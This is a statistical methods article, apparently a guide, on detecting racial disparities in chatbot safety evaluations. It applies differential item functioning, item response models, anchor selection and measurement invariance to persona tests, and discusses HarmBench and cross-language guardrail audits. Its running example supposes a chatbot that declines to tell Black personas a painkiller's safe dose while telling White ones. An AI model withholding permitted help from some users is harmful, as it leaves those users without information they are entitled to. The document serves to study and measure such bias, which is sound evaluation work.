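Percentages are easier to picture than odds ratios. If Black personas had received safe answers to item 2 as often as White personas in the same band, their rate would have been 50%, but it was 33.3%. Of the 30.7-point raw gap, 14 points are therefore associated with the lower overall safety of the Black personas' runs, and 16.7 are specific to item 2.

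The test developer ETS converts the odds ratio to its delta scale:

$$
\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha
$$

For item 2, delta is about −2.09. The minus sign means that the item is harder, in that a safe answer is less likely, for the focal group (the one the testers are concerned about) than for the reference group. *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, published by the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives the usual range of delta as about −3 to +3.

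Testers then sort items into three classes, using the rules in NCES's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria* (2008). An item is in class A, which counts as no DIF, if the absolute value of its delta is below 1 or its delta is not significantly different from 0. It is in class C, strong DIF, if the absolute value is above 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in class B. An absolute value of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 1.5, and an absolute value of 1.5 means they differ by a factor of about 1.9.

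Item 2 goes into class B, just short of class C. Its delta is 2.09 in size, with a standard error of about 0.69, and would have to reach about 2.14 to be significantly larger than 1 at the one-sided 5% level. With the same percentages and about 300 runs instead of 270, the item would be in class C, even though the chatbot's behavior would be identical. The class therefore depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the difference.

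Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. A persona-testing team that reviews only its class C items may therefore overlook serious problems. It would do better to report each item's delta with its margin of error and review the items with the largest deltas first.

### Uniform and non-uniform differences

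A single odds ratio describes an item well if the groups differ by about the same amount at every level of safety. Testers call this pattern uniform DIF. Item 2 is close to uniform, with odds ratios of 2.4, 2.3 and 3.0 in the three bands.

DIF is non-uniform if the difference in log odds between groups changes with overall safety. Suppose a third item has the same White results as before, but Black personas received safe answers in 30 of 60 runs in the low band, 24 of 40 in the middle and 14 of 20 in the high band. Black personas then received safe answers more often than White personas in the low band (50% against 30%) and less often in the high band (70% against 90%). These differences nearly cancel, so the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.88 and delta is +0.3, which puts the item in class A. According to Stata's manual, the method is formally a test of uniform DIF. It does sometimes detect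 non-uniform DIF.

Logistic regression can detect both. Let $S$ be the run's overall score and $G$ equal 1 for Black personas and 0 for White ones. The model for one item is

$$
\ln \frac{P(\text{safe})}{1 - P(\text{safe})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3\,(S \times G)
$$

The term $\beta_1$ measures how much more often safer runs answer this item safely. If $\beta_3$ is zero, $\beta_2$ is the difference between the groups at every score, so a nonzero $\beta_2$ indicates uniform DIF. A nonzero $\beta_3$ means the difference changes with the score. The team fits the model with and without $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ and tests whether they improve the fit.

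With the bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, item 2 has a $\beta_2$ of about −0.9 and a $\beta_3$ close to zero. For item 3, $\beta_3$ is about −1.1 and statistically significant, so the regression detects what the Mantel–Haenszel test missed. Item 3 may be more urgent for the insurer, because the company will probably buy one of the safer chatbots, and those are the ones that treat Black personas worse on this item.

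Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant, so testers also look at how much the group terms add to the variation the model explains. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) traces a common pair of cut-offs, 0.035 and 0.07, to a simulation study by Jodoin and Gierl, who converted them from the cut-offs for a different DIF method. Neither these cut-offs nor the delta classes come from persona data, so a team can use them to rank items but has little reason to treat them as the boundary between harmless and harmful DIF. Wallin and Huang also warn against uncritically applying one method's cut-offs to another.

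### Estimating the latent trait

Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression both use the overall score as a proxy for the latent trait, the run's underlying tendency to respond safely. The proxy is imperfect because chance affects scores. If Black personas score lower on average, a high-scoring run with a Black persona is more likely to have scored high by chance than a run with a White persona and the same score, so the two runs may differ on the latent trait.

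If all the items distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones equally well, the total score contains all the information in the answers about the trait, and comparing runs with exactly equal totals is fair when no item has DIF. Otherwise, matching on the total doesn't guarantee a fair comparison even if no item has DIF, as Wallin and Huang point out. The risk may be modest in practice. The simulations in ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* varied test length, sample size, ability and item properties, and none of these produced false Mantel–Haenszel flags at an unexpected rate. But ACT, an American test developer, was studying tests for people, whose scores usually vary more than those of one chatbot run many times.

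Item response models estimate the trait along with the properties of the items. In the two-parameter model, a run with trait level $\theta$ answers item $j$ safely with probability

$$
P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j\theta + d_j)}}
$$

The discrimination $a_j$ describes how sharply the item separates safer runs from less safe ones. The intercept $d_j$ describes how easy it is, and $-d_j/a_j$ is the trait level at which a run has an even chance of answering safely. To test for DIF, the team lets the item behave differently for Black personas:

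$$
\ln \frac{P_j(\theta)}{1 - P_j(\theta)} = (a_j + \gamma_j)\,\theta + d_j + \delta_j
$$

Item $j$ has uniform DIF if $\gamma_j$ is zero and $\delta_j$ is nonzero, and non-uniform DIF if $\gamma_j$ is nonzero. The model also lets the groups differ in average $\theta$, and this difference is the general part of the gap. The team needs anchor items to separate this general part from DIF.

The likelihood-ratio test compares two versions of this model. One forces the item to have the same parameters in both groups, with likelihood $L_c$, and the other lets them differ, with likelihood $L_v$. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) gives the test statistic as

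$$
G^2 = 2 \ln \frac{L_v}{L_c}
$$

If the item has no DIF, $G^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Suppose the log-likelihood is −1,204.3 for the constrained version and −1,198.8 for the free one, so $G^2$ is 11. The free version has two additional parameters, so any value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level, and the team would flag the item.

Work on translated tests suggests that discrimination deserves attention. Dhar and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model separately in each of 11 languages and measured how far the languages agreed on the ranking of the mathematics items, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated rankings would give about 0.09. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Translating a question changes far more of it than swapping a name does, so these figures don't transfer to personas. But they show that an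 item can keep roughly the same difficulty ranking while separating good models from poor ones much less sharply, which a test for uniform differential item functioning alone would miss.

The insurer's judge also gives scores from 1 to 7, and reducing them to safe or unsafe discards information. An ordinal version of the model handles each step of the scale:

$$
\ln \frac{P(\text{score} \ge r)}{P(\text{score} < r)} = a_j\theta - \kappa_{jr} + \delta_{jr}
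$$

Here $\kappa_{jr}$ sets how hard it is to reach score $r$ on item $j$, and $\delta_{jr}$ is the additional shift for Black personas at that step. If the only large shift is between scores 6 and 7, the replies to Black personas may just be slightly less polished. A large shift between scores 2 and 3 would mean that more Black personas receive dangerous advice.

### Few models, narrow scores and nearly perfect answers

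All of these methods need a reasonable number of runs. NCES uses guidelines of 700 pupils in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. If the insurer tested 20 chatbots once per group, the delta for an item answered safely in about 60% of runs would have a standard error of about 1.5. The delta would have to reach about 3, at the edge of the usual range, to differ significantly from zero. The team can easily add runs, but repeated runs of the same chatbot are not independent evidence about chatbots in general.

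With small samples, Mantel–Haenszel is usually the safest choice because it estimates only one number per item. Logistic regression avoids arbitrary score bands but needs enough runs at different scores to estimate the interaction. The two-parameter model requires the most estimates and makes sense mainly for a large test with many models.

Matching also requires scores that vary within each group and overlap between groups. If the team runs a single chatbot repeatedly and the runs differ only by chance, overall scores on 200 items will have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Suppose that chatbot answers safely 65% of the time for White personas and 45% of the time for Black ones. Almost no run from one group will have a match in the other. Each band then contains only one group and adds zero to both sums in the Mantel–Haenszel formula, so the odds ratio is undefined. Logistic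 regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating each group's results to scores that its runs never reached. Item discrimination would also be hard to estimate with an item response model, since the runs within each group barely differ in safety.

Matching therefore fails when a consistent chatbot has a large gap, which is when the insurer most needs to know which items show it. The experiment allows the team to use a simpler method, which is to calculate the raw gap on every item and compare it with the average gap across items. Log odds are better than percentage points for this, because a fall from 99% to 95% safe is only four points even though unsafe answers become five times as common.

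Combining several chatbots gives a wider spread of scores but can produce misleading DIF. Suppose one chatbot answers safely 80% of the time for White personas and 70% for Black personas, while a weaker one manages 70% and 60%. Matching at 70% compares the stronger chatbot's Black personas with the weaker one's White personas. If the stronger chatbot does worst on medication items, those items will show DIF against Black personas, even if neither chatbot has a larger racial gap on medication than on anything else. To prevent this, the team can form separate bands for each chatbot, provided that the two groups' scores overlap within each one.

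Safety tests are often further limited because modern chatbots answer nearly everything safely. Stewart and colleagues set aside three of their four datasets because models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. Suppose a single item has 3 unsafe answers among the 150 White personas' runs and 3 among the 120 Black personas' runs. If we ignore the bands, delta is about −0.5. One more unsafe answer to a Black persona moves it to −1.2, and another moves it to −1.8. If one group has no unsafe answers, the odds ratio is zero or infinite, or can't be calculated, and ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate.

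Statistical penalties can keep such estimates finite, but they can't make up for having too few failures in the data. The team could write harder items, use the full 1-to-7 scale, or group similar items and count failures by topic. Rare failures are still worth reading one by one, because a single reply that recommends a fatal dose is serious whatever its effect on delta.

### Reading a flagged item

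School testers have experts review flagged items rather than relying on the statistic alone. NCES sends class C items to a committee of test developers and subject specialists, who examine the language and content and judge whether the extra difficulty is unfairly related to group membership. The field has long been better at flagging items than at explaining the flags. *Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (Zumbo, 2007) describes a period when researchers concentrated on better ways to flag items rather than on why DIF occurred.

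Some flags occur by chance. The ACT report warns that when the share of flagged items is low, near 5%, a sizable proportion of those flags may be false alarms. Among the insurer's 200 items, a test at the 5% level would flag about ten even if none had DIF. A school can't easily repeat an exam with new pupils, but the insurer's team can rerun the flagged items with new names and see which differences return.

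For items that show differential functioning, the team reads the transcripts. Suppose item 2 is about how many painkillers a user with back pain can take. In many conversations with Black personas, the chatbot declines to discuss doses and suggests seeing a doctor, so the user never learns the safe maximum. The chatbot may be responding to the persona's name. It could also be responding to what the user simulator writes, if the simulator has Black personas ask for "something stronger" more often. Or the chatbot may behave the same way with everyone, and the judge may treat the refusal as sensible caution only when the user is White.

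In human testing, these explanations are hard to tell apart. Testers can record how people approach a question, such as how long they take, but Wallin and Huang caution that a difference that shrinks after adjusting for such behavior doesn't prove that the behavior caused it. In a persona test, the team can change one part and run the item again. The team can give both groups identical follow-up messages, which removes the simulator's contribution, and have the judge score the saved replies with the names hidden. If the odds ratio stays near 2.4 after both changes, the chatbot's response to the name is the most likely cause.

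Even when the chatbot causes a difference between groups, the difference may not be wrong. Replies to the item about an infected rash may correctly differ, so a rubric that expects identical ones would be wrong and needs to be replaced. But there is no justification for telling other users a painkiller's maximum dose and withholding it from Black users. That difference is a harm specific to the item's topic, so the item should stay in the test.

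A flag with an unknown cause is not a reason to delete an item either. Dhar and colleagues compared translated items with their English versions and traced much of the instability across languages to specific items that became harder or easier in translation. If a team removed those items, it would not learn whether they were badly translated or whether models really were worse at them in some languages.

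Deleting items with DIF can do more damage in a persona test. Suppose ten of the insurer's 200 items are about painkillers and have a 20-point gap in safe answers, while the other 190 have none. The overall gap is 1 point. A script that removes items with DIF would reduce the overall gap to zero, and the insurer would conclude that its chatbot treats both groups equally.

Psychometricians sometimes keep a flagged item but give it separate parameters for each group. Wallin and Huang note that this preserves information for scoring within a group but changes how the item contributes to comparisons between groups. The adjustment can be fair to pupils who were given a badly translated question. But if it were applied to the painkiller items, they would be treated as harder to answer safely for Black users, and the chatbot would be held to a lower standard on them. The insurer should instead leave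 the scores unadjusted and report the gap on painkillers separately from the gap on everything else.

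## Anchor items and the shifts that item tests cannot see

Suppose the insurer's team tests all 200 items for differential item functioning (DIF) and flags none, while the chatbot's advice to Black personas still scores 0.4 points lower overall. The team can't conclude from this that the test is sound and the gap is real. Item tests detect items that shift differently from the rest, so they miss an artifact that shifts every item by the same amount.

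### Two explanations with the same predictions

The simplest item response model has one parameter per item, its difficulty $b_j$. A run with safety level $\theta$ answers item $j$ safely with probability

$$
P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_j)}}
$$

Only the difference between $\theta$ and $b_j$ matters. Add a constant $c$ to the safety level of every run with a Black persona, and add the same $c$ to the difficulty of every item for Black personas. Then

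$$
(\theta + c) - (b_j + c) = \theta - b_j
$$

and every predicted probability stays the same.

Suppose a typical run with a White persona has a safety level of 1 and answers an item of difficulty 0 safely 73% of the time. With a Black persona, the figure is 62%. The run's safety level may be only 0.5 with the Black persona, or it may still be 1 while every item is 0.5 harder for Black personas. Both explanations predict the same results on every item, so collecting more runs can't distinguish them.

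The first explanation is that the chatbot is less safe with Black personas. The second would hold if the judge marked every reply to a Black persona more strictly, or if the cue changed every prompt in some irrelevant way. An analysis that assumes no DIF will report the first. Item tests would also flag nothing if a uniform artifact cancelled out a real disparity.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, show that when items can also differ in discrimination across groups, the responses leave the spread of a group's trait undetermined as well as its average. If the judge hardly distinguishes good replies from bad ones for Black personas, the chatbot's safety can appear less variable for those personas.

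### What an anchor assumes

The team can break the tie by assuming that one item, the anchor, is equally difficult for both groups. If item 1 is the anchor, $c$ has to be zero, and any difference on item 1 must come from the trait. But the assumption may be wrong. The table adapts an example from Wallin and Huang's review, *Differential Item Functioning*, to five of the insurer's items. Each row splits the same results into a general gap and item-specific gaps, in log odds. Negative values mean that Black personas do worse.

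| Anchor | General gap | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Item 5 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average of all five | −0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 | −0.32 | −0.52 |

With item 1 as the anchor, the responses imply that the chatbot treats the groups equally except on two topics. With item 5, the same responses imply that it is less safe with Black personas in general but that three topics offset this.

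Comparisons between items don't depend on the anchor. In every row, item 5 is 0.2 worse than item 4 and 0.8 worse than item 1 for Black personas. The team can therefore report that the gap is larger on item 5 than on item 1, though it can't infer from this which item is at fault.

The choice of anchor also affects results in practice. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyzes a 13-item exam that two groups took in back-to-back sessions. When item 1 was the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups, but with another anchor, only three items differed substantially, including item 1.

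Random assignment doesn't solve the problem. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) applies an item response model to a drug's effects on individual symptoms. It defines the general effect as the effect on the average item and treats each symptom's deviation from that average as uniform DIF caused by the treatment. This approach, which corresponds to the last row of the table, is a sensible default for a persona experiment because the average effect on a given set of items is well defined. But that average still includes anything the judge or the cue does to all the items.

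### Choosing anchors from the data

Few teams know in advance which items are safe to use as anchors, so most methods pick them from the responses.

Purification starts by treating all items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. Suppose 60 of the insurer's 200 items are harder for Black personas by 1 unit of log odds and the other 140 are fair. With all 200 as anchors, the general gap comes out at −0.3, so the fair items look 0.3 easier for Black personas than they should. With enough runs, the test flags many of the fair items too, and the procedure may discard good anchors along with bad ones. Halpin (2022) reports in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that the two-stage version of purification fails to control false flags when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction.

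Halpin's alternative, robust scaling, treats items with DIF as outliers. The team fits the model to each group separately, setting the average trait to zero in both. The difference in an item's estimated difficulty between the two fits is then that item's own estimate of the general gap, $g_j$. The method averages these estimates, with weights proportional to

$$
w_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{g_j - \hat g}{k_j}\right)^2\right)^2
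$$

where $\hat g$ is the current estimate of the general gap and $k_j$ is the item's margin of error. An item further than $k_j$ from $\hat g$ gets a weight of zero. The method recalculates $\hat g$ and the weights until they settle. In the example, the 140 fair items agree on a gap of zero, and the other 60 drop out.

Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, proves that with enough respondents the estimate converges to the most common value of $g_j$. The estimate is therefore correct if fewer than half of the items have DIF, even if those items are all off by the same amount. If every item with DIF is off by a different amount, two items without DIF are enough. These results apply only when the margins of error are much smaller than the real differences between items, which requires many runs.

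Halpin also suggests comparing the robust estimate with a plain average over all items. If the plain average is 0.5 standard deviations and the robust estimate is 0.4, ignoring DIF overstates the group difference by 0.1. The insurer could run this check before testing any item, to see whether a minority of items drives the overall gap. Equal estimates don't rule out DIF, since items that favor opposite groups can cancel out.

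But the most common gap isn't necessarily the real one. Suppose the chatbot treats both groups equally, but the judge is harsher on Black personas' replies to 120 open-ended items and fair on 80 items with factual answers. Robust scaling will treat the judge's bias as the general gap and discard the 80 fair items as outliers that favor Black personas. If the judge is equally biased against Black personas on all 200 items, the plain and robust estimates will agree, but both will be wrong.

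Other methods choose the split that minimizes the total size of the item-specific gaps. In the one-parameter model, this means taking the median item as the reference, which gives the first row of the table above. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) builds confidence intervals and tests on this principle. These methods assume that DIF is sparse. Wallin and Huang warn that when DIF is pervasive, the methods may still return a solution with few DIF items, but the split between the trait and the items then means little.

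All of these methods are partly circular because they look for anchors in the same responses that they later test for DIF. They choose items that are stable relative to one another, so if the judge lowers every score for Black personas, the items all move together and each still looks like a good anchor. Halpin also objects that the later tests treat the anchors as known from the start, although chance helped to select them. The team could reduce this second problem by choosing anchors with half of its runs and testing for DIF with the other half, but this would not reveal a shift shared by all the items, which would be present in both halves.

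### When one score mixes several traits

Matching on total score can also flag items that aren't flawed, as with Zieky's geometry question in a test that is mostly algebra. Suppose half of a test consists of direct requests for harmful information and half of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. One developer's models refuse 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the copyright requests, while another's refuse 70% of each. Both average 70%, so when models are matched on the total, the first developer's models refuse direct requests 20 percentage points more often and copyright requests 20 points less often. A DIF test could flag every item, even if each works identically for any two models that are equally inclined to refuse that kind of request.

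Stewart and colleagues found this pattern in October 2026 when they audited HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful content. They used results for 81 models on 398 prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. The prompts were 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had judged every response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect safety score. Models passed 67% of the items on average.

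One trait did not explain the results well. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them with models that assumed different numbers of traits. The best one-trait model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with one trait per type of request, which did better in all five repetitions. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while scores on copyright requests correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603. They suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions slightly after they removed the copyright items, so copyright explains only part of the problem.

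They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall pass rates (86.6% and 88.9%). To set a strict threshold for flagging items, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recorded the largest chance difference on any item in each set. The table shows how many items exceeded the threshold for each score used to match the models.

| Models matched on | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
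|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm topics | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags disappeared when the comparison was between models with a similar tendency to refuse the same type of request. Both Mantel–Haenszel flags that remained under topic matching were for cybercrime items.

The decline in flagged items is less complete under a looser threshold that gives each item a 5% chance of a false flag. Mantel–Haenszel then flags 94 items using the overall score and 50 using separate scores for each type of request, while chance would produce about 20. Many smaller differences between the developers may remain.

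Stewart and colleagues don't take the result as evidence that developers' models behave alike, because scores for one type of request come from the same items being tested. Matching on those scores can hide a real difference in how two developers' models handle that type. The insurer could run into the same problem. Its ten painkiller items had a 20-point gap in safe answers, and a test that matched runs on overall safety would flag them. If the team matched runs on a separate painkiller score instead, the whole gap would count as a difference in "painkiller safety" and the flags would probably disappear, even though the Black personas would still be getting worse advice about painkillers.

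The groups in the audit are also small, and models from one developer share training methods. The 11 Anthropic models therefore provide less information than 11 unrelated ones would, and this clustering may have inflated the original count of 13 flags. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and the results depend on HELM's two judges.

A second comparison in the audit illustrates the identification problem. The 48 closed models, which are available only through a company's service, passed 77.6% of the items on average, while the 33 open models, whose weights anyone can download, passed 50.7%. Yet no item crossed the strict threshold under any of the scoring methods, and the 27-point gap is spread across the items much as a general difference in refusal would predict. A real difference is the most likely explanation, but the lack of flags isn't evidence for it, because judges that were uniformly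 stricter with open models could have produced the same pattern.

### Two comparisons across languages

Two studies from 2026 come closer to a persona test because they give the same models the same prompts in different languages. Neither study used demographic personas.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of 16 models on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Their model separates a language's overall effect from its effects on particular prompts. For model configuration $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, the log odds of a safe response are

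$$
\alpha_i\left[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\right]
$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the configuration's safety in English, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much that safety changes in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, and its discrimination is $\alpha_i$. The language effect $\gamma_L$ makes all prompts harder or easier by the same amount, while $\tau_{iL}$ is the remaining shift for a single prompt, which is its DIF.

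Separating $\gamma_L$ from $\tau_{iL}$ requires anchors. The researchers first removed prompts that nearly every configuration or almost none answered safely. Purification, the usual way of finding anchors, then left none, because hardly any prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. They instead chose the 40 prompts that differed least between English and the other languages, and assumed their DIF was close to zero.

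Even with good anchors, adding the same amount to $\gamma_L$ and to every configuration's $\delta_{jL}$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the responses alone whether the prompts are harder or the models are less safe in Swahili. How the shift is divided between the two terms depends on the statistical assumptions about them. In a persona test, $\gamma_L$ would be the artifact and the average $\delta_{jL}$ would be the real disparity.

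The standard Mantel–Haenszel classes were also unreliable. About 32% of the comparisons between a prompt's English version and a translation gave no result, because some bands had too few responses. Nearly all the prompts fell in class C, which indicates strong DIF. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to large language effects, which reached about 0.7, while the class limits were designed for small ones. For an item with a discrimination of 1, a shift of 0.7 that matching failed to remove would produce a delta of about 1.6, above the class C limit of 1.5. The supposedly stable anchors had a larger median delta (3.94) than the other prompts (2.94), which the researchers consider an artifact of the method's instability. Logistic regression gave more plausible results. It flagged the anchors for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the remaining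 prompts, so the anchors were better than the other prompts but not free of DIF.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF, and checked how many of these their method wrongly chose as anchors.

| Share of prompts with DIF | Bad anchors when DIF goes both ways equally | Bad anchors when all DIF goes one way |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
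| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts have DIF in the same direction, the method does worse than choosing anchors at random, which would give a set with about 50% free of DIF. A harsh judge or an awkward cue is likely to produce this kind of DIF, because it would lower most of one group's scores rather than raise some and lower others. So choosing anchors for their stability is least reliable against the artifacts that worry persona testers most.

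The choice of reference group also affects which prompt-specific gaps look largest. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a team repairing the top 100 would work on a substantially different list depending on the reference language.

In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues reported DIF tests on translated questions from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and Global MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Averaged over languages, 48.3% of the MGSM items they tested and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed significant DIF relative to English. The shares ranged from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% on MMLU, and Swahili had the highest share, or tied for it, on both. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed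 the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

These percentages depend on how the researchers chose their anchors, which were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. On MGSM, the anchors were 63 of the 250 items, so only the 187 least stable items were tested, which partly explains the high share flagged. If none of the anchors had DIF, the 48.3% would correspond to about 36% of the whole test.

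Stable rankings don't guarantee stable items, either. If a clumsy translation made every problem harder by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change, and the lower scores would look like the models were weaker at mathematics in that language. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so a biased judge is less of a concern than it would be with safety advice.

### What would change with demographic personas

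A translation can introduce errors that affect only one item. Zhang and colleagues found a prompt about hot-wiring a car that had become one about warming a car. A name in the chatbot's memory leaves the question untouched, so there is less reason to expect a third or half of the items to shift on their own. Item-specific gaps should be rarer and smaller, and the Mantel–Haenszel classes may hold up better. (Dialect is an intermediate case, since it also rewrites the prompt.)

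The shared shift, in contrast, becomes more of a problem, because the same cue accompanies every item, the same simulator plays every persona and the same judge reads every transcript. Any of them could lower a group's scores on every item. When item-specific gaps are small, nearly all the items will also look like suitable anchors. The insurer might get a cleaner DIF analysis than either language study and be no closer to knowing whether its gap is real.

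An anchor would also mean something different when comparing personas rather than languages. A mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, but good advice about a rash may depend on skin color, so a question about a rash is a poor anchor even if the chatbot and the judge handle it perfectly. English is a natural reference for questions written in English, but treating White personas as the reference is only a convention. The team should check whether its list of flagged items changes when it uses a no-cue version as the reference.

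### Evidence from outside the item scores

Since the item scores can't separate a shared artifact from a real disparity, the team needs other information. Persona testers have an advantage over schools because they can make their own anchors. If the insurer's team has the judge score identical replies under White and Black names, as in the swap test, it knows rather than assumes that the replies are equally good, except on questions like the one about the rash.

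The team can't use these anchors to check the cue or the simulator. It has to check the cue by rerunning the test with other cues, and the simulator by rerunning it with identical follow-up messages.

Human ratings are more useful evidence than ratings from additional judge models, which may share errors, as the models in *Plausible but Not Valid* did when they answered as Lithuanian employees. If people who can't see the personas also rate the replies to Black personas about 0.4 points lower, the judge is unlikely to explain the gap, and the remaining possible causes are the chatbot, the cue and the simulator.

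## Measurement invariance: whether a total score means the same for each group

Many evaluations report one total or average over several criteria. If some criteria favor one group, the groups' scores can differ even when the chatbot serves both equally well. This can't happen when measurement invariance holds. Psychologists usually test for invariance with a factor model, which describes how the score on each item depends on the latent trait.

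Suppose the insurer's judge now scores every conversation from 1 to 7 on ten criteria, such as whether the chatbot named the warning signs, gave the right dose and explained itself clearly. Each criterion is an item, and the latent trait is the safety of the advice in that conversation.

### Intercepts, loadings and errors

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, writes the standard model for the score of conversation $i$ on item $j$ as

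$$
x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\xi_i + \delta_{ij}
$$

The trait level of the conversation is $\xi_i$, and researchers usually set its average in the reference group to zero. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score when the trait is zero. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the number of points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error $\delta_{ij}$ covers everything else and averages out to zero. The average score of group $g$ over all items is therefore

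$$
\bar{x}_g = \bar\tau_g + \bar\lambda_g\,\kappa_g
$$

where $\kappa_g$ is the group's average trait level and the bars mark averages over the items.

Suppose three of the ten criteria concern tone, and the judge gives White personas 0.3 points more on each of them for equally safe advice. Their average over the ten criteria is then $3 \times 0.3 / 10 = 0.09$ points higher, even though the groups do not differ in the trait.

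Unequal loadings create a bias that depends on how safe the conversations are, so the team can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. If the average loading is 0.8 for White personas and 0.5 for Black ones, conversations at a trait level of 0 score the same in both groups. At a level of 1, White personas score 0.3 points higher, and at −1 they score 0.3 points lower.

### What each level permits

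Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance. Each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What the team can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | Whether the same traits appear at all |
| Metric | Loadings too | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts too | Average trait levels |
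| Strict | Error variances too | The spread of the raw scores |

Claiming that the chatbot is less safe with Black personas involves comparing averages, which requires equal intercepts. The comparison doesn't require equal error variances, because errors have no effect on raw averages in the formula above, although some researchers ask for them.

Errors do matter when the team compares single conversations. Suppose the insurer reviews every conversation that scores below some limit, and both groups have the same average trait level. The share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait, $\omega$, is 0.9 for White personas and 0.6 for Black ones. Sočan shows that the best estimate of how far a conversation's trait level is from the average is then $\omega$ times its score's distance from the average, measured in trait units. If a conversation from each group scores 2 units below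 average, the estimated trait level is 1.8 units below average for the White persona and 1.2 for the Black one. The same low score is weaker evidence of unsafe advice to the Black persona, even though the intercepts and loadings are equal.

### Testing the levels in order

The team first fits the model to both groups, requiring only that they share the same structure. It then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the error variances, and checks at each step how much worse the model fits.

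A chi-square test can compare each step with the last, but with a large sample it flags trivial differences. Most researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI):

$$
\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B}
$$

Here $M$ is the team's model, $B$ is a baseline model in which the items are unrelated, and $df$ is each model's degrees of freedom. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. By the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if imposing it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.010.

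The rule's result depends on how unevenly a bias is spread across the criteria, which is a poor guide to how much the bias distorts the average. Suppose every criterion has a standard deviation of 1 and a loading of 0.8, and the two groups are the same size. The table shows three ways to produce the same false gap of 0.09, with the approximate fall in CFI that each would cause in a very large sample.

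| Bias in favor of White personas | False gap | Fall in CFI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 on three criteria | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.15 on six criteria | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.09 on all ten criteria | 0.09 | 0 |

Only the first fails the test. The last is the constant shift that item tests also miss.

The fall in CFI also depends on how much the scores vary. If the standard deviation of every criterion were 0.5 instead of 1, the bias of 0.15 on six criteria would lower the CFI by about 0.02, enough to fail the test. Simulated people often give answers that are too uniform, so a shift that would pass the test among real people could fail it among personas. *Plausible but Not Valid* cites an argument that personas defined by a single attribute collapse into a few generic types.

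Methodologists have criticized the rule too. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews evidence that the common cutoffs do not generalize well. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a limit of 0.002 worked well in their simulations. That limit would detect the bias on six criteria but still miss the bias on all ten. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data* adds that cutoffs derived from continuous scores often work poorly for ratings on a short scale, such as a judge's scores from 1 to 7.

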